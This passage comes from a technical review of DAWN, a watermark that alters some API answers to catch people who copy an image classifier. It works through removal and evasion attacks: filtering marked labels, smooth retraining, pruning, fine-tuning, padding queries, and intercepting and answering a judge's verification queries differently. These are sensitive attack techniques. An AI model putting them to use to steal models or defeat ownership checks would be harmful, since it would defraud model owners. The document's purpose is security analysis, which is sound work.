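If a copier could tell which answers the API had altered, they would leave those answers out and the surrogate would never learn the watermark. The copier doesn't need to find them all. At a tolerated error rate of 0.5, the ownership test fails once slightly more than half of the marks are lost. A copier with plenty of images can also discard many genuine answers along with the altered ones and still have enough left to train the surrogate.

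### Repeating a query with small changes

The simplest check is to send each photograph again with a few pixels changed and discard it if the answers differ. If the API chooses which responses to alter by hashing the exact pixels, this check finds nearly all the altered responses with two queries per photograph.

DAWN counters this by hashing a coarse summary of the photograph. Szyller and colleagues considered making the summary with an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and rebuilds them) or by hiding some pixels and rounding the others. They chose the output of a middle layer of the victim model because it needs no extra training and the copier, who doesn't have the victim's parameters, can't compute it.

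They tested the summary on 10,000 handwritten digits, 121 of them marked. They sent ten perturbed versions of each digit at five perturbation sizes and counted how often both the summary and the predicted class stayed the same.

| Size of perturbation | Unchanged, all digits | Unchanged, marked digits |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 99.30% | 73.88% |
| Second largest | 99.63% | 85.12% |
| Middle | 99.64% | 85.70% |
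| Second smallest | 99.71% | 88.84% |
| Smallest | 99.81% | 92.98% |

Szyller and colleagues conclude that about 85% of the trigger set stays in the copier's data for perturbations of up to 0.1. But these percentages appear to count queries rather than digits, since 85.12% corresponds to 1,030 of the 1,210 perturbed versions of the marked digits. A copier can discard a digit as soon as one of its ten versions gets a different answer. If the changes were independent, only about 20% of the marks would survive this check at the second-largest perturbation, and 48% at the smallest. If the changes were concentrated in a few digits, up to 85% and 93% would survive. The copier would lose at most 3.7% of the digits at the second-largest perturbation. The published figures don't show how the changes were distributed, so we can't tell whether most of the watermark would survive or very little of it.

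Marked digits were also much less stable than the rest, which is strange because the secret key chooses them at random. The test probably recorded changes in the decision to mark a digit, not changes in the summary itself. When a digit's summary changes, DAWN nearly always stops marking it if it was marked, but starts marking it only about 1.2% of the time if it wasn't. If the summary changed in 15% of all queries, the decision would change in about 0.36% of them, and the measured rate was 0.37%. The other rows fit about as well. The summary was therefore probably stable in 74 to 93% of cases, and the figures above 99% are a poor measure of its stability.

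A copier who keeps the majority answer instead of discarding the image would remove far fewer marks from these digits, because most versions of a marked digit still receive the false label. Larger changes such as rotation, shifting or recolouring might work better. Szyller and colleagues expect the summary to withstand these changes as well as the victim's predictions do, since both come from the same network, but they didn't test this. The summary may be less robust, because the hash changes if any of the summary's 100 bits flips, while a prediction changes only if another class becomes the most probable. If each bit had an independent 1% chance of flipping, all 100 would stay the same only 37% of the time.

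The owner could make the summary coarser, but each decision to mark would then affect a larger family of similar photographs, including those from honest customers. Szyller and colleagues also consider a copier who probes for these families. They argue that a classifier behaves unpredictably on synthetic images and that the copier sees only the returned labels, not whether they were marked.

Szyller and colleagues left the summary out when they trained surrogates, so their surrogates learned marks that one extra query per photograph would have exposed. The marks in the digit test were better hidden, but no surrogate was trained on them. Chakraborty and colleagues object that DAWN fails if a copier sends several close images and only one gets a false label. This is true of the version used in the experiments, but true of the full design only when the summary differs between those images.

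Using the summary would also weaken the evidence from each mark. In the PRADA attack on the digit model, the copier makes all 25,600 queries from 100 real images by doubling the set eight times. If the queries fell into groups of ten with the same summary, the 109 marks would come from about 11 groups. An unrelated model would tend to give the same answer to every query in a group, so the marks would count as closer to 11 independent matches than 109.

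### Averaging the answers

Lukas and colleagues designed an attack called smooth retraining specifically against DAWN. The copier queries the API with several randomly transformed versions of each image, such as different crops, and trains the surrogate on the average of the returned probabilities. They used three queries per image.

Suppose the API rates two versions of a photograph 90% heron and 3% kingfisher, and rates a marked third version 6% heron and 90% kingfisher. The averages are 62% heron and 32% kingfisher, so the surrogate learns the right answer. If the API marks 1% of queries independently, at least two of the three versions are marked in only about 0.03% of cases. That is about 15 of 50,000 images, compared with 500 false labels without averaging.

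The attack was part of a study of 29 removal attacks against eleven watermarks. Seven of the attacks change the images that a copy receives, 15 modify a finished model, and seven train a new one. Lukas and colleagues counted an attack as successful if watermark accuracy fell below the thresholds they derived from unmarked models and the copy was at most five points less accurate than the victim. They let both the attacker and the owner choose their settings. The attacker's score was the copy's test accuracy if the attack succeeded and zero otherwise, and the owner chose the settings that kept this score lowest. For DAWN, the owner could mark 1% or 2% of responses.

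The table shows whether DAWN's watermark survived when they trained new networks on the API's answers.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining, same architecture | Survived | Removed |
| Ordinary retraining, different architecture | Survived | Removed |
| Transfer learning (starting from a network trained on other images) | Survived | Removed |
| Smooth retraining | Removed | Removed |

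On CIFAR-10, smooth retraining was the only single attack that removed DAWN. The best attack on each watermark in the study reduced the copied model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point, so the averaging in smooth retraining cannot have reduced accuracy much. On ImageNet, the best attack on DAWN reduced accuracy by at most two points, but the copier could remove DAWN there without averaging.

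Lukas and colleagues don't publish DAWN's exact watermark accuracy under these attacks, or say separately whether label smoothing and noise in the copy's inputs each removed the watermark. They report that transfer learning combined with label smoothing removed all eleven watermarks on both datasets. They also write that transfer learning alone removed every watermark on CIFAR-10, which contradicts the table. The table is probably right, because elsewhere they call smooth retraining the only attack that removed DAWN on that dataset.

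They describe DAWN's summary as part of the scheme but don't report how often it recognised the transformed images. If it had recognised all three versions of most images, DAWN would have given them the same false label and averaging would have changed nothing. The attack's success suggests that random crops usually change the summary, or that the tests ran without it. The same attack threatens other schemes that alter an API's outputs, as *Neural Honeytrace* notes, unless they alter the outputs for every version of an image in the same way.

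### Two studies with different copiers in mind

Lukas and colleagues conclude that none of the eleven watermarks is robust in practice, while Szyller and colleagues conclude that DAWN's watermark can't be removed without making the copy unusable. Much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about the copier.

| | Szyller and colleagues | Lukas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant images | Scarce in most real attacks | The victim's whole training set, without labels |
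| Queries | As few as possible | Up to three per image |
| Knowledge of the watermark | None during training | Knows which scheme the owner uses |
| Watermark accuracy needed to identify a copy | 50% in the deployment example | 16.41% on CIFAR-10, 0.61% on ImageNet |
| Share of responses marked | At most 0.43% in deployment | 1 or 2% |

The lower thresholds favour the owner. Lukas and colleagues would say the watermark had survived in a CIFAR-10 copy that kept 20% of the marks, but the 50% test would miss that copy. The higher marking rate also favours the owner because it gives them more marks to test. DAWN therefore failed under conditions that were fairly generous to the owner, except those concerning data and queries.

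Computing costs are unlikely to stop someone from copying a model. Lukas and colleagues estimate that training an ImageNet network on rented hardware costs about $43 from scratch and $10 with transfer learning. Lukas's doctoral thesis, *Analyzing Threats of Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2024), lists smooth retraining among the attacks that need only API access and unlabelled images from the victim's domain.

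Access to those images matters much more, and the two groups partly agree on this. When Lukas and colleagues gave the copier only photographs from a different collection, almost all the watermarks they tested on CIFAR-10 survived, and the ImageNet copies were too inaccurate to be useful. They didn't include DAWN in this test. Szyller and colleagues concede that DAWN can't protect a model from a copier with unlimited natural images. Their claim that removal ruins the copy therefore applies only to copiers short of data, such as someone copying a classifier of medical scans.

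### Looking for marks inside a trained network

A copier can look for marked images without sending extra queries by training a first network on all the answers and examining how it processes each image. Activation clustering, a method for finding backdoors, uses the outputs of the last hidden layer, from which the network chooses a class. It compresses these outputs to three numbers per training image and splits the images into two clusters. If a backdoor is present, the smaller cluster should contain the tampered images, which the copier can then discard.

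Szyller and colleagues applied this to six networks, each with 250 marks.

| Network | Share of training images in small clusters | Share of marks in small clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, MNIST-5L | 22.2% | 22.0% |
| Traffic signs, GTSRB-5L | 5.9% | 23.6% |
| Ten objects, CIFAR10-9L | 9.4% | 1.2% |
| Traffic signs, pretrained | 40.9% | 36.8% |
| Ten objects, pretrained | 37.8% | 31.6% |
| 256 objects, pretrained | 42.5% | 49.6% |

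Discarding the small clusters would remove a reported average of 26.8% of the marks and 26.4% of the clean data, so the copier might as well discard images at random. (The six individual results average 27.5% for the marks.) The method had one partial success, on the small traffic-sign network, where the small clusters held four times as many marks as chance would predict. Even there, more than three-quarters of the watermark would remain. On CIFAR10-9L, the method did much worse than chance.

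The method also scores how cleanly the two clusters separate, which should indicate whether a network contains a backdoor. The scores averaged 0.44 with the watermark and 0.42 without it, so they did not help detect it.

Clustering works on backdoors whose images share a feature, such as a yellow square in the corner, because the network learns to respond to that feature and its response groups the images together. DAWN's marked images share no such feature. The network learns to label one heron "kingfisher" from the reeds behind it and another from the angle of its wing, so the marked images are scattered among the correctly labelled ones. If the method has to form two clusters, it probably separates natural varieties, such as birds in flight and birds on a branch.

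Neural Cleanse and TABOR, two other methods for finding backdoors, search for a fixed pattern that changes the predicted class when added to an image. DAWN adds no pattern to its images, so Szyller and colleagues expect these methods to fail too.

### Filtering out noisy labels

A copier can treat DAWN's marks as noisy labels, and methods for training on noisy labels don't require the errors to resemble each other. Networks usually learn isolated false labels late, so one common method trains a network briefly, calculates the loss on each training example, and discards the examples with the highest loss. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the example's label. If the network gives a probability of 0.1% to "kingfisher", the false label on the marked heron, the loss is 6.9. If it gives a probability of 90% to "heron" for a correctly labelled heron, the loss is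 0.1.

The timing could be difficult, because the DAWN experiments showed no visible delay before the networks learned the marks. If a copier waited too long, the marks would no longer have a high loss.

The copier can avoid this problem by splitting the API's answers in half, training a network on each half, and using each network to check the other half. Neither network can have memorised the marks it checks, so its predictions will match the false labels only by chance. Liu and colleagues found that this happens about 1% of the time for independent models on CIFAR-10, so the check finds about 99% of the marks, without correct labels or further queries.

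This check also flags genuine answers that the networks get wrong. Suppose each network agrees with 85% of the genuine answers in the other half. Among 50,000 bird photographs with 200 marks, the copier would flag about 198 marks and 7,470 genuine answers. Discarding them all would leave 42,332 photographs, about two of them marked. But many of the discarded genuine answers would be for the hardest photographs, such as the young heron in unusual plumage, where the victim's answers are most valuable. The copier could keep more genuine answers by discarding only the answers with the highest loss.

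Some of Lukas and colleagues' results suggest how many images a copier would lose this way on CIFAR-10. Their victim had a test accuracy of 94.2%, and about 20,000 images were enough to train a copy within five points of it. A network trained on half of the 50,000 images should therefore be at least 89% accurate. Even if this network and the victim never erred on the same image, they would disagree on at most 17% of new images. After discarding every disagreement, the copier would still have about 41,000 images, twice as many as they need. This is only a rough estimate, because losing the hardest images might matter more than how many are lost.

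The main experiments on DAWN didn't include a filter that finds altered responses before training. Szyller and colleagues tried only activation clustering, and none of the 29 attacks that Lukas and colleagues studied removes suspicious training examples. Such a filter needs no trigger set and little extra computing, so its absence leaves a serious gap in the evidence that copiers can't find DAWN's marks.

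The filter should work less well for copiers without relevant images. In KnockOff, the copier might send photographs of dogs and furniture to a traffic-sign classifier. The genuine answers are then hard to predict, so the two networks would disagree with many of them and the altered answers would stand out less. In PRADA, many queries are near-copies of one another. If DAWN's summary gave several near-copies the same false label and they were split between the two halves, each network would learn the label and fail to flag it. The copier could prevent this by keeping all queries derived from the same real image in one half.

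### Checking the answers against another model

DAWN assumes that the copier has no prior expectation about the answer to a query and accepts the API's response as true. Its argument that clients can't recognise marked responses depends partly on this assumption. But a copier could ask a second model the same question and suspect the API's answer when the two disagree.

This assumption was already doubtful in 2019. The KnockOff copier starts with a network trained on ImageNet, which has already learned much about what objects look like. The filter above shows that a half-trained surrogate also gives the copier an expectation of what the API should return. Lukas and colleagues point out that people share pretrained networks freely online, and some need only ten labelled examples per class to become accurate on ImageNet. Today a copier can also ask a general-purpose public model whether a photograph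 contains a heron or a kingfisher.

A public model can be good enough to catch false labels without being good enough to replace the victim. Suppose the copier has two public bird classifiers, each right 80% of the time, and discards an answer only when both agree on a different species. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 64% of the photographs, so they will catch about 64% of the false labels and leave too few for a test that requires 50%. They will agree on the same wrong species for at most 4% of the photographs, so the copier will lose no more than about 2,000 of the 50,000 genuine answers. In practice, models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, so the loss could be greater.

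The copier could also keep the flagged photographs and query the API with two transformed versions of each. That would take about 4,200 extra queries, compared with 100,000 for smooth retraining on the whole collection. People could also check the flagged photographs by hand, for a small fraction of the cost of labelling all 50,000.

The false label affects how well cross-checking works. If the shuffle turns a heron into an egret, a weak second model could easily accept the label. However, when the victim model assigns nearly all the probability to its top class, the shuffle may produce an absurd answer. The owner could restrict marks to plausible mistakes, but unrelated models would then match them more often by chance, and the ownership test would need more marks.

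If an API returns all its probabilities, a copier may be able to spot the altered responses without a second model. Suppose the victim model usually ranks bee-eater second for real kingfishers, but a marked heron comes back as 90% kingfisher, with heron and egret next. The probabilities are normal in size, but the combination of species is unusual, and a copier with thousands of responses could learn which combinations are normal. The copier would need the secret key to undo the shuffle, but not to notice it. Szyller and colleagues did not test this attack. Returning only the predicted class would prevent it.

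Cross-checking is weakest where the victim model can do something that no public model can, such as recognise a rare disease in a scan. Images for these tasks are also the hardest for a copier to obtain. DAWN's assumptions about data and prior expectations therefore tend to hold or fail together, and both are least realistic for everyday photographs, which make up most of the datasets in its experiments.

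### Discarding answers and padding the trigger set

A copier can weaken the watermark without identifying any marks, by discarding answers at random. The marks are spread evenly through the data, so discarding 60% of the answers removes about 60% of the marks and leaves a watermark accuracy of about 40%. Szyller and colleagues accept that this works, but consider it unrealistic because it either reduces the copy's accuracy or requires more images and queries. They write that a copier who discards x% of the data needs x% more to compensate. This is an underestimate, since a copier who discards half the answers must make twice as many queries to end up with the same amount of data. They refer to an appendix for the loss of accuracy, but it contains no experiment on discarding data.

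Lukas and colleagues' measurements suggest that a copier with plenty of images can discard many of them with little loss. On CIFAR-10, 20,000 of the 50,000 images were enough for a copy within five points of the victim, so a copier could discard 60%. With transfer learning, about 5,000 were enough, which raises that share to about 90%. On ImageNet, the copier needed at least 500,000 of the 1.28 million images.

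The objection about scarce data also doesn't apply if the copier sends extra queries that they never intend to use. DAWN alters responses to these queries at the usual rate and adds the affected queries to the client's trigger set, but the surrogate doesn't train on them. The extra images can be any public photographs, even irrelevant ones. The surrogate loses no accuracy because it still trains on every useful answer.

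In the digit example, the copier needs 25,600 useful queries, and 109 of the responses to them are marked. Adding 38,400 padding queries increases the trigger set to about 273 marked responses. A surrogate that memorised all 109 marks from the useful queries would have a watermark accuracy of 40% and would not be identified as a copy at e = 0.5. A match with any trigger set the owner registered while the queries were arriving is enough to identify a copy. This would catch a copier who sent all the useful queries first, but not one who mixed in the padding from the start.

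Padding hides the copy from a test based on a fixed percentage, but it doesn't remove the evidence. Even if an unrelated model had a 10% chance of matching each mark, the probability of it matching 109 out of 273 would be only about 10⁻³⁸. A judge could therefore set the acceptable chance of a false match in advance and calculate the required number of matches from the size of each trigger set. If unrelated models match 1% of marks, the copier would need about 10,900 marks, or roughly 2.6 million queries, before 109 matches would be expected by chance. Random discarding leaves similar evidence unless the copier discards nearly everything. Filtering is a greater threat to the owner, because a surrogate that never trained on the marks matches almost none of them.

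## Altering the finished copy or blocking the ownership test

The copier controls the surrogate even when it carries the watermark, so they can query it for free, change its parameters and decide what their own API returns when a judge tests it. A copier with plenty of public photographs can remove DAWN's watermark by copying the surrogate. With few images, copying reduces accuracy more, but the copier may be able to recognise the judge's queries instead.

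### Copying the surrogate

In a second extraction, the copier sends new images to the surrogate and trains another network on the surrogate's outputs. Since the surrogate labels most images outside the trigger set normally, the new training data should contain few false labels.

Szyller and colleagues tested this with both of their extraction attacks. In KnockOff, the copier used 100,000 ImageNet photographs to copy the victim model and a different 100,000 to copy the surrogate. In PRADA, the copier split the real images between the two extractions and used more synthetic images to make up the number of queries. For digits and traffic signs, this split left five real images per class for each extraction.

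| Attack and task | First copy's test accuracy | Second copy's test accuracy | Second copy's watermark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, handwritten digits | 71.10% | 49.06% | 11.11% |
| PRADA, traffic signs | 50.66% | 29.51% | 3.36% |
| PRADA, ten kinds of object | 45.7% | 37.80% | 3.04% |
| KnockOff, traffic signs | 97.72% | 97.30% | 17.64% |
| KnockOff, ten kinds of object | 88.41% | 84.85% | 11.88% |
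| KnockOff, 256 kinds of object | 71.98% | 70.95% | 9.67% |

None of the second copies comes near the 50% that the ownership test requires at e = 0.5. The KnockOff copies lost 0.4 to 3.6 points of test accuracy, so they are still useful. The PRADA copies lost up to 22 points and are probably useless.

Szyller and colleagues concede that DAWN can't stop a copier with unlimited natural images, and these results support them. The concession is broader than it sounds, because the traffic-sign copier had only 200,000 general photographs from a public dataset. If KnockOff can copy a model at all, the copier can probably repeat the extraction with other photographs, and the second extraction sends no queries to the victim.

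DAWN is less certain to work when data are scarce, because dividing the real images weakened the PRADA copies. The first digit copy reached 71.10%, compared with 78.93% with all 100 images. A real copier could use all 100 both times and generate new synthetic images for the second extraction. At a marking rate of 0.426%, DAWN would mark 0.4 of the 100 on average, so the copier would risk little by reusing them. Some new synthetic images might still lie close enough to marked ones for the surrogate to repeat the false labels.

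The 17.64% that remains on the traffic-sign copy corresponds to nine matches out of 51. If unrelated models match one time in 43, the chance of nine matches is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is good evidence against a single client named in advance, but not against one found by searching through a million. If unrelated models match 1% of the time, the chance falls to 2 × 10⁻⁹. Perhaps neither rate applies here, because the triggers were ImageNet photographs, for which a traffic-sign classifier has no right answer, and the altered answer may have been the victim's close second choice. The second copy could then match because it imitates the victim well, without having inherited any marks, and unrelated models might match more often too.

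### Fine-tuning the surrogate

The copier can also keep the surrogate and continue training it on its own answers to new images. Szyller and colleagues tested this with the same images and training settings as for the second extraction. Watermark accuracy fell to between 4% and 23%, and the three KnockOff copies ended within 0.2 points of the test accuracies in the table above.

Fine-tuning worked better than a second extraction for copiers with few images, because the surrogate kept much of what it had learned. Accuracy fell from 71.10% to 63.67% for the digit copy, from 50.66% to 42.09% for the traffic-sign copy, and from 45.7% to 38.41% for the ten-object copy. Szyller and colleagues consider these copies too inaccurate to use, since they are 35 to 49 points less accurate than the victim models. But removing the watermark accounts for only seven to nine points of that gap, and the rest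 comes from the first extraction. The results are therefore better evidence that PRADA produces poor copies than that removing the watermark would ruin a good one.

Szyller and colleagues, in their summary of DAWN's properties, cite earlier work to argue that fine-tuning doesn't remove watermarks of this kind. Their own results contradict this, and so do those of Shafieinejad and colleagues, who removed owner-trained watermarks with heavy regularisation followed by fine-tuning.

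### Pruning

Engineers usually prune a network to make it smaller or faster. A copier might also prune to delete the false labels, which could work if the parameters that store them contribute little to ordinary answers. Szyller and colleagues pruned all six copies from their main extraction experiment and concluded that removing the watermark this way makes a copy useless. The table gives test accuracy, then watermark accuracy.

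| Copy | No pruning | 40% pruned | 50% pruned | 75% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, handwritten digits | 79% / 100% | 78% / 100% | 78% / 100% | 71% / 62% |
| PRADA, traffic signs | 61% / 98% | 44% / 50% | 31% / 20% | 4% / 4% |
| PRADA, ten kinds of object | 61% / 71% | 48% / 55% | 45% / 17% | 10% / 16% |
| KnockOff, traffic signs | 98% / 73% | 98% / 51% | 97% / 33% | 46% / 12% |
| KnockOff, ten kinds of object | 88% / 100% | 87% / 91% | 86% / 81% | 37% / 8% |
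| KnockOff, 256 kinds of object | 72% / 94% | 68% / 71% | 64% / 61% | 5% / 6% |

The KnockOff traffic-sign copy is a clear exception. Setting half of its parameters to zero reduced its watermark accuracy from 72.54% to 33.34%, so it would fail the test at e = 0.5, while its test accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, to 97.41%. However, the paper elsewhere reports a watermark accuracy of 100% for this copy before any parameters were removed, and a copy that started at 100% might have stayed above 50%.

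The evidence of copying would also survive. A score of 33.34% means 17 matches out of 51. An unrelated model would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ of reaching that score, even if it matched one time in 43 on average. An owner who had set e at 0.7 in advance could identify this copy with confidence.

Pruning is also unreliable for the copier, who can't measure watermark accuracy. They could prune until test accuracy starts to fall, but on the ten-object KnockOff copy that would leave about 81% of the watermark. Szyller and colleagues tested no pruning levels between 50% and 75%, where this copy might have lost its watermark while still being useful. They also write that they pruned parameters at random. Networks usually tolerate heavy pruning only if the smallest parameters are removed first, so it is surprising that random pruning did so little harm.

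### Comparison with other watermarks

In *Customized Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks via Label Distribution Perturbation*, Chien and Shen (2022) compared DAWN with five watermarks that the owner builds into the model. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with each watermark and applied the same attacks to all six. The table gives watermark accuracy for four of the six. The schemes define this measure differently, so changes along a row mean more than differences between rows.

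| Watermark | Before attack | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then retraining | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract trigger images (WNN) | 100% | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| Signature in the parameters (RIGA) | 100% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Signal in the probabilities (CosWM) | 88% | 83% | 76% | 84% |
| DAWN | 89% | 0% | 0% | 86% |

DAWN was the weakest of the six against fine-tuning and one of only two to survive distillation. Both results depend on which images Chien and Shen used. They fine-tuned on the same CIFAR-10 training set that DAWN's triggers came from, apparently with its correct labels, so the network was trained again on each marked photograph with the right answer. This would explain a watermark accuracy of exactly zero, which is lower than most unrelated models would score. A copier who has only the API's answers would not have those correct labels.

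The distillation test also reused the CIFAR-10 training images, but with labels from the marked network. That network repeated the false labels, and the new network learned them. Szyller and colleagues' second extraction used new photographs, and the ten-object copy kept only 11.88% of the watermark. To remove DAWN's watermark by distillation, a copier therefore has to avoid the images they sent to the victim's API.

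Reusing those images passes on the watermark even to much smaller networks, which is further evidence that a copier can't avoid it just by choosing a small one. In Chien and Shen's tests, a network with 272,282 parameters, about a fortieth the size of ResNet18, kept 72% of the watermark.

The DAWN network in this comparison had a test accuracy of 79%, compared with 95% for an unmarked one. (The paper reports a drop of 26.1 points, but its own figures give 16.) Chien and Shen attribute the drop to the conflict between the marked images and similar images with correct labels. However, Szyller and colleagues' pretrained network reached 90% on the same task with 250 marks, so poorly chosen training settings may be the cause instead.

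Chien and Shen also object that DAWN leaves the victim model itself unmarked, so someone who steals the model file gets a network with no watermark. An owner worried about both file theft and extraction would need a second watermark.

### Neural Dehydration

Szyller and colleagues tested versions of second extraction and fine-tuning that need many new images. *Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that needs few or none, so it may be a threat where DAWN's defence is strongest. The attacker must have the network's parameters, which the owner of a surrogate has.

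The attack first tries to reconstruct the trigger images from the network. For each class c, it starts with a batch B of random images and adjusts them to minimise

Σ L(f(x), c) + α Σ (‖μₗ(B) − μₗ‖² + ‖vₗ(B) − vₗ‖²)

The first sum runs over the images x in the batch and is small when the network f assigns them to class c with high confidence. The second runs over all but the last two of the network's batch-normalisation layers, each of which stores the average μₗ and variance vₗ of the signals that passed through it during training. Matching these statistics makes the reconstructed images more closely resemble the training data, including any triggers. Further terms keep the images smooth. The attacker then trains the network to give other answers to the reconstructions, and includes a small set of ordinary images to preserve its accuracy.

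Some reconstructions resemble ordinary members of the class, and unlearning those would damage the network. Lu and colleagues therefore unlearn only the half of the reconstructions that least activate the neurons most characteristic of the batch. They also check whether all the triggers share one label. If so, the network's answers for that class tend to be unusually stable under random noise, and the attacker needs to treat only that class.

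With 1,000 labelled images, 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack removed all ten watermarks tested, and every network kept at least 90% of its original accuracy. With 2,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset, it removed nine. With no images, it removed all five watermarks that use a single label.

Lu and colleagues did not test DAWN or any other API watermark. The only scheme they tested that was designed to survive extraction was EWE, and they attacked it in the owner's own network. Of the schemes they tested, the closest to DAWN is EW, which gives false labels to ordinary images. With 1,000 images, the attack brought EW below the level that separates marked from unmarked networks and reduced test accuracy from 92.9% to 88.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images left EW almost intact.

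It is hard to predict how well this attack would work against DAWN. The attack relies on owners showing the triggers to the network unusually often, which leaves traces in the stored averages. Each of DAWN's marks appears in a surrogate's training no more often than any other image, and together they make up less than 0.5% of its data, so the averages should hold little trace of them. But marks learned less thoroughly may also be easier to erase. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) reports that a different removal attack worked about as well on copies made by extraction as on the original networks.

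If the attack transfers, it will help most when a copier has too few images for a second extraction. With 2% of the training data, extraction produced networks with 46 to 49% test accuracy, while Neural Dehydration kept 88 to 93%. But a copier with only 100 digit images has a tenth as many as that test used, and the version of Neural Dehydration that needs no images doesn't work on watermarks with many labels, like DAWN's.

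### Recognising the judge's queries

A copier can leave the watermark in place and stop the judge from finding it. Someone who steals a network with an owner-trained watermark has never seen the triggers, but a copier who faces DAWN has sent every trigger to the victim's API. The copier can save all of these queries without knowing which were marked. The copier's own API can then check each incoming query against the saved ones and return a different answer for any that match.

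Szyller and colleagues found that a lookup took 28 to 44 milliseconds with a hash table, which finds exact matches without comparing the query with every stored image. Most of that time was spent hashing the query, and the delay wouldn't noticeably slow the service.

The judge can defeat an exact lookup by changing each trigger slightly. Szyller and colleagues added noise at several levels and measured watermark accuracy.

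| Copy | No noise | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, handwritten digits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| PRADA, traffic signs | 98% | 96% | 88% | 66% | 37% |
| PRADA, ten kinds of object | 71% | 70% | 51% | 32% | 20% |
| KnockOff, traffic signs | 73% | 67% | 55% | 29% | 22% |
| KnockOff, ten kinds of object | 100% | 99% | 92% | 67% | 40% |
| KnockOff, 256 kinds of object | 94% | 90% | 52% | 19% | 6% |

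At a noise level of 0.1, the judge loses at most six points. At 0.25, two of the copies barely pass the test. The judge should also measure how often unrelated models match at the same noise level, because they make more errors with noise.

The copier now has to find the stored image most similar to each query. Comparing one query with 100,000 ImageNet photographs took about 7.4 seconds, which Szyller and colleagues consider too slow for a working service. They add that an honest customer's image may also resemble a stored one, so the copier would sometimes give that customer a wrong answer.

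### Whether the search is too slow

The 7.4 seconds come from comparing all 150,528 values of each photograph, which the copier doesn't need to do. Reducing the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels leaves 3,072 values each. It also averages the noise over blocks of 49 pixels, which makes the noise seven times weaker. Szyller and colleagues' program took 625 milliseconds to search 50,000 images of this size, so 100,000 would take about 1.3 seconds.

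Specialised software was already far faster before DAWN appeared. *ANN-Benchmarks* (2018) reports about 24,000 searches a second on one graphics processor for a program that compares each query with every stored item. An approximate method, which examines only the most promising part of the collection, reached 61,000 a second while finding 99% of the true nearest neighbours. These programs received queries in large batches, so a single query would take longer than the averages suggest, but it would not inherently take seconds.

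The collection isn't too large to search either. Standard tests for nearest-neighbour search software include 100,000 images of 9,216 values each, according to *A Multilabel Classification Framework for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2019). In *KiseKloset for Fashion Retrieval and Recommendation* (2025), approximate search took nearly the same time for 30,000 items as for 300,000, and one method found 98% of the true neighbours. At that rate, a copier would miss about two of 109 triggers, while the judge needs 55 matches.

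The copier could also compare the surrogate's internal outputs instead of pixels. The last hidden layer of ResNet34 produces 512 numbers per image, which the surrogate already computes to answer each query. If noise changed these numbers so much that the copier couldn't recognise the image, it would probably also change the surrogate's answer, and the judge would no longer get a match.

Noise does little to hide which photograph a query came from. Suppose the judge adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each of the 150,528 values, and two unrelated photographs typically differ by 0.25 per value. The noisy query is then about 97 from its original and 137 from an unrelated photograph, because the noise adds to the difference between the photographs. Random variation changes these distances by less than one. A copier using a fixed distance limit might confuse the noisy query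 with an ordinary one, but it can instead check whether one stored image is much closer than the rest. This would work less well for PRADA, where many stored images are near-copies of one another.

False alarms needn't do much harm either. The copier could pass suspicious queries to a second network trained on different images, rather than refusing them or answering at random, and that network would usually give an honest customer the right answer. If 1% of genuine queries were diverted this way, test accuracy could fall by at most one percentage point.

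The time argument therefore fails, although nobody has tested a complete system of this kind against DAWN. The judge could respond by cropping, rotating or recolouring the triggers, but would have to measure how much of the watermark survives. DAWN's procedure has no other way to catch the copier, because an accused company hands over its model only to contest a verdict, and a copier who blocks the test never receives one. A court that could inspect the copier's servers would find both the surrogate and the stored queries.

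### Detecting or outvoting the triggers

Attacks on the test are older than DAWN. In *Have You Stolen My Model?*, Hitaj and Mancini (2018) trained a detector to tell abstract trigger images from ordinary ones and returned a random answer for any image it flagged. *BlockDoor* (2024) describes a similar wrapper around a stolen model for three kinds of owner-trained trigger. These methods need triggers that look unusual or have something added to them, as many owner-trained triggers do. DAWN's triggers are unmodified images from the copier's own queries, so a detector that doesn't use the stored queries can't tell them from the other images.

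Hitaj and Mancini's other attack is a greater threat. The copier steals several models from different companies and returns the answer that gets the most votes. Each model carries a different watermark, so the others usually outvote it on its own triggers. When the copier combined three digit classifiers, each owner could verify 34% of their trigger set on average, and this fell to 25.5% with seven.

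A copier could try this against DAWN with a single victim by splitting the API's answers into three parts and training a network on each. Only one network would have memorised any given altered answer. Suppose the other two are each right 85% of the time and err independently, with errors spread evenly over nine wrong classes. If the copier breaks ties at random, the vote would give the altered answer to about 11% of the triggers, compared with 34% for abstract images. The rate is lower because two networks that both recognise a heron will agree on it, while their answers to an abstract image are close to random.

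Voting doesn't require stored queries or new images, and the judge can't defeat it by adding noise. However, each network learns from only a third of the answers, and the service has to run all three networks for every query. A copier with enough images to train each network on a third of them may find it simpler to extract the surrogate a second time.

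## Watermarks designed to survive removal

DAWN's scattered wrong labels don't fit the rest of what the surrogate learns, so a copier can filter them out or train them away without losing the rest. Later designs tie the watermark to something the copier needs, such as the features that identify a kingfisher or the probabilities that make copying easier. Most require the owner to retrain the victim model.

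### Entangled watermarks

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, began by examining why ordinary trigger sets don't transfer to a surrogate. They trained a small digit classifier to give a wrong label to images with a white square in the corner, and recorded which of its 32 hidden neurons were activated. Images with the square activated different neurons from ordinary digits, and fewer of them. A copier who sends only ordinary digits rarely activates those neurons, so the surrogate doesn't learn what they do.

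The design makes watermarked and ordinary images use the same neurons. In the bird example, the owner adds a small square to photographs of herons, labels them "kingfisher", and trains the network until its hidden layers respond to them much as they do to real kingfishers. A surrogate that learns to recognise kingfishers from ordinary queries should then also label the altered herons "kingfisher", even though the copier never sent one to the owner's model.

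The owner measures how well the two groups mix with the soft nearest neighbour loss. For N images with hidden-layer outputs x₁ to x_N, it is

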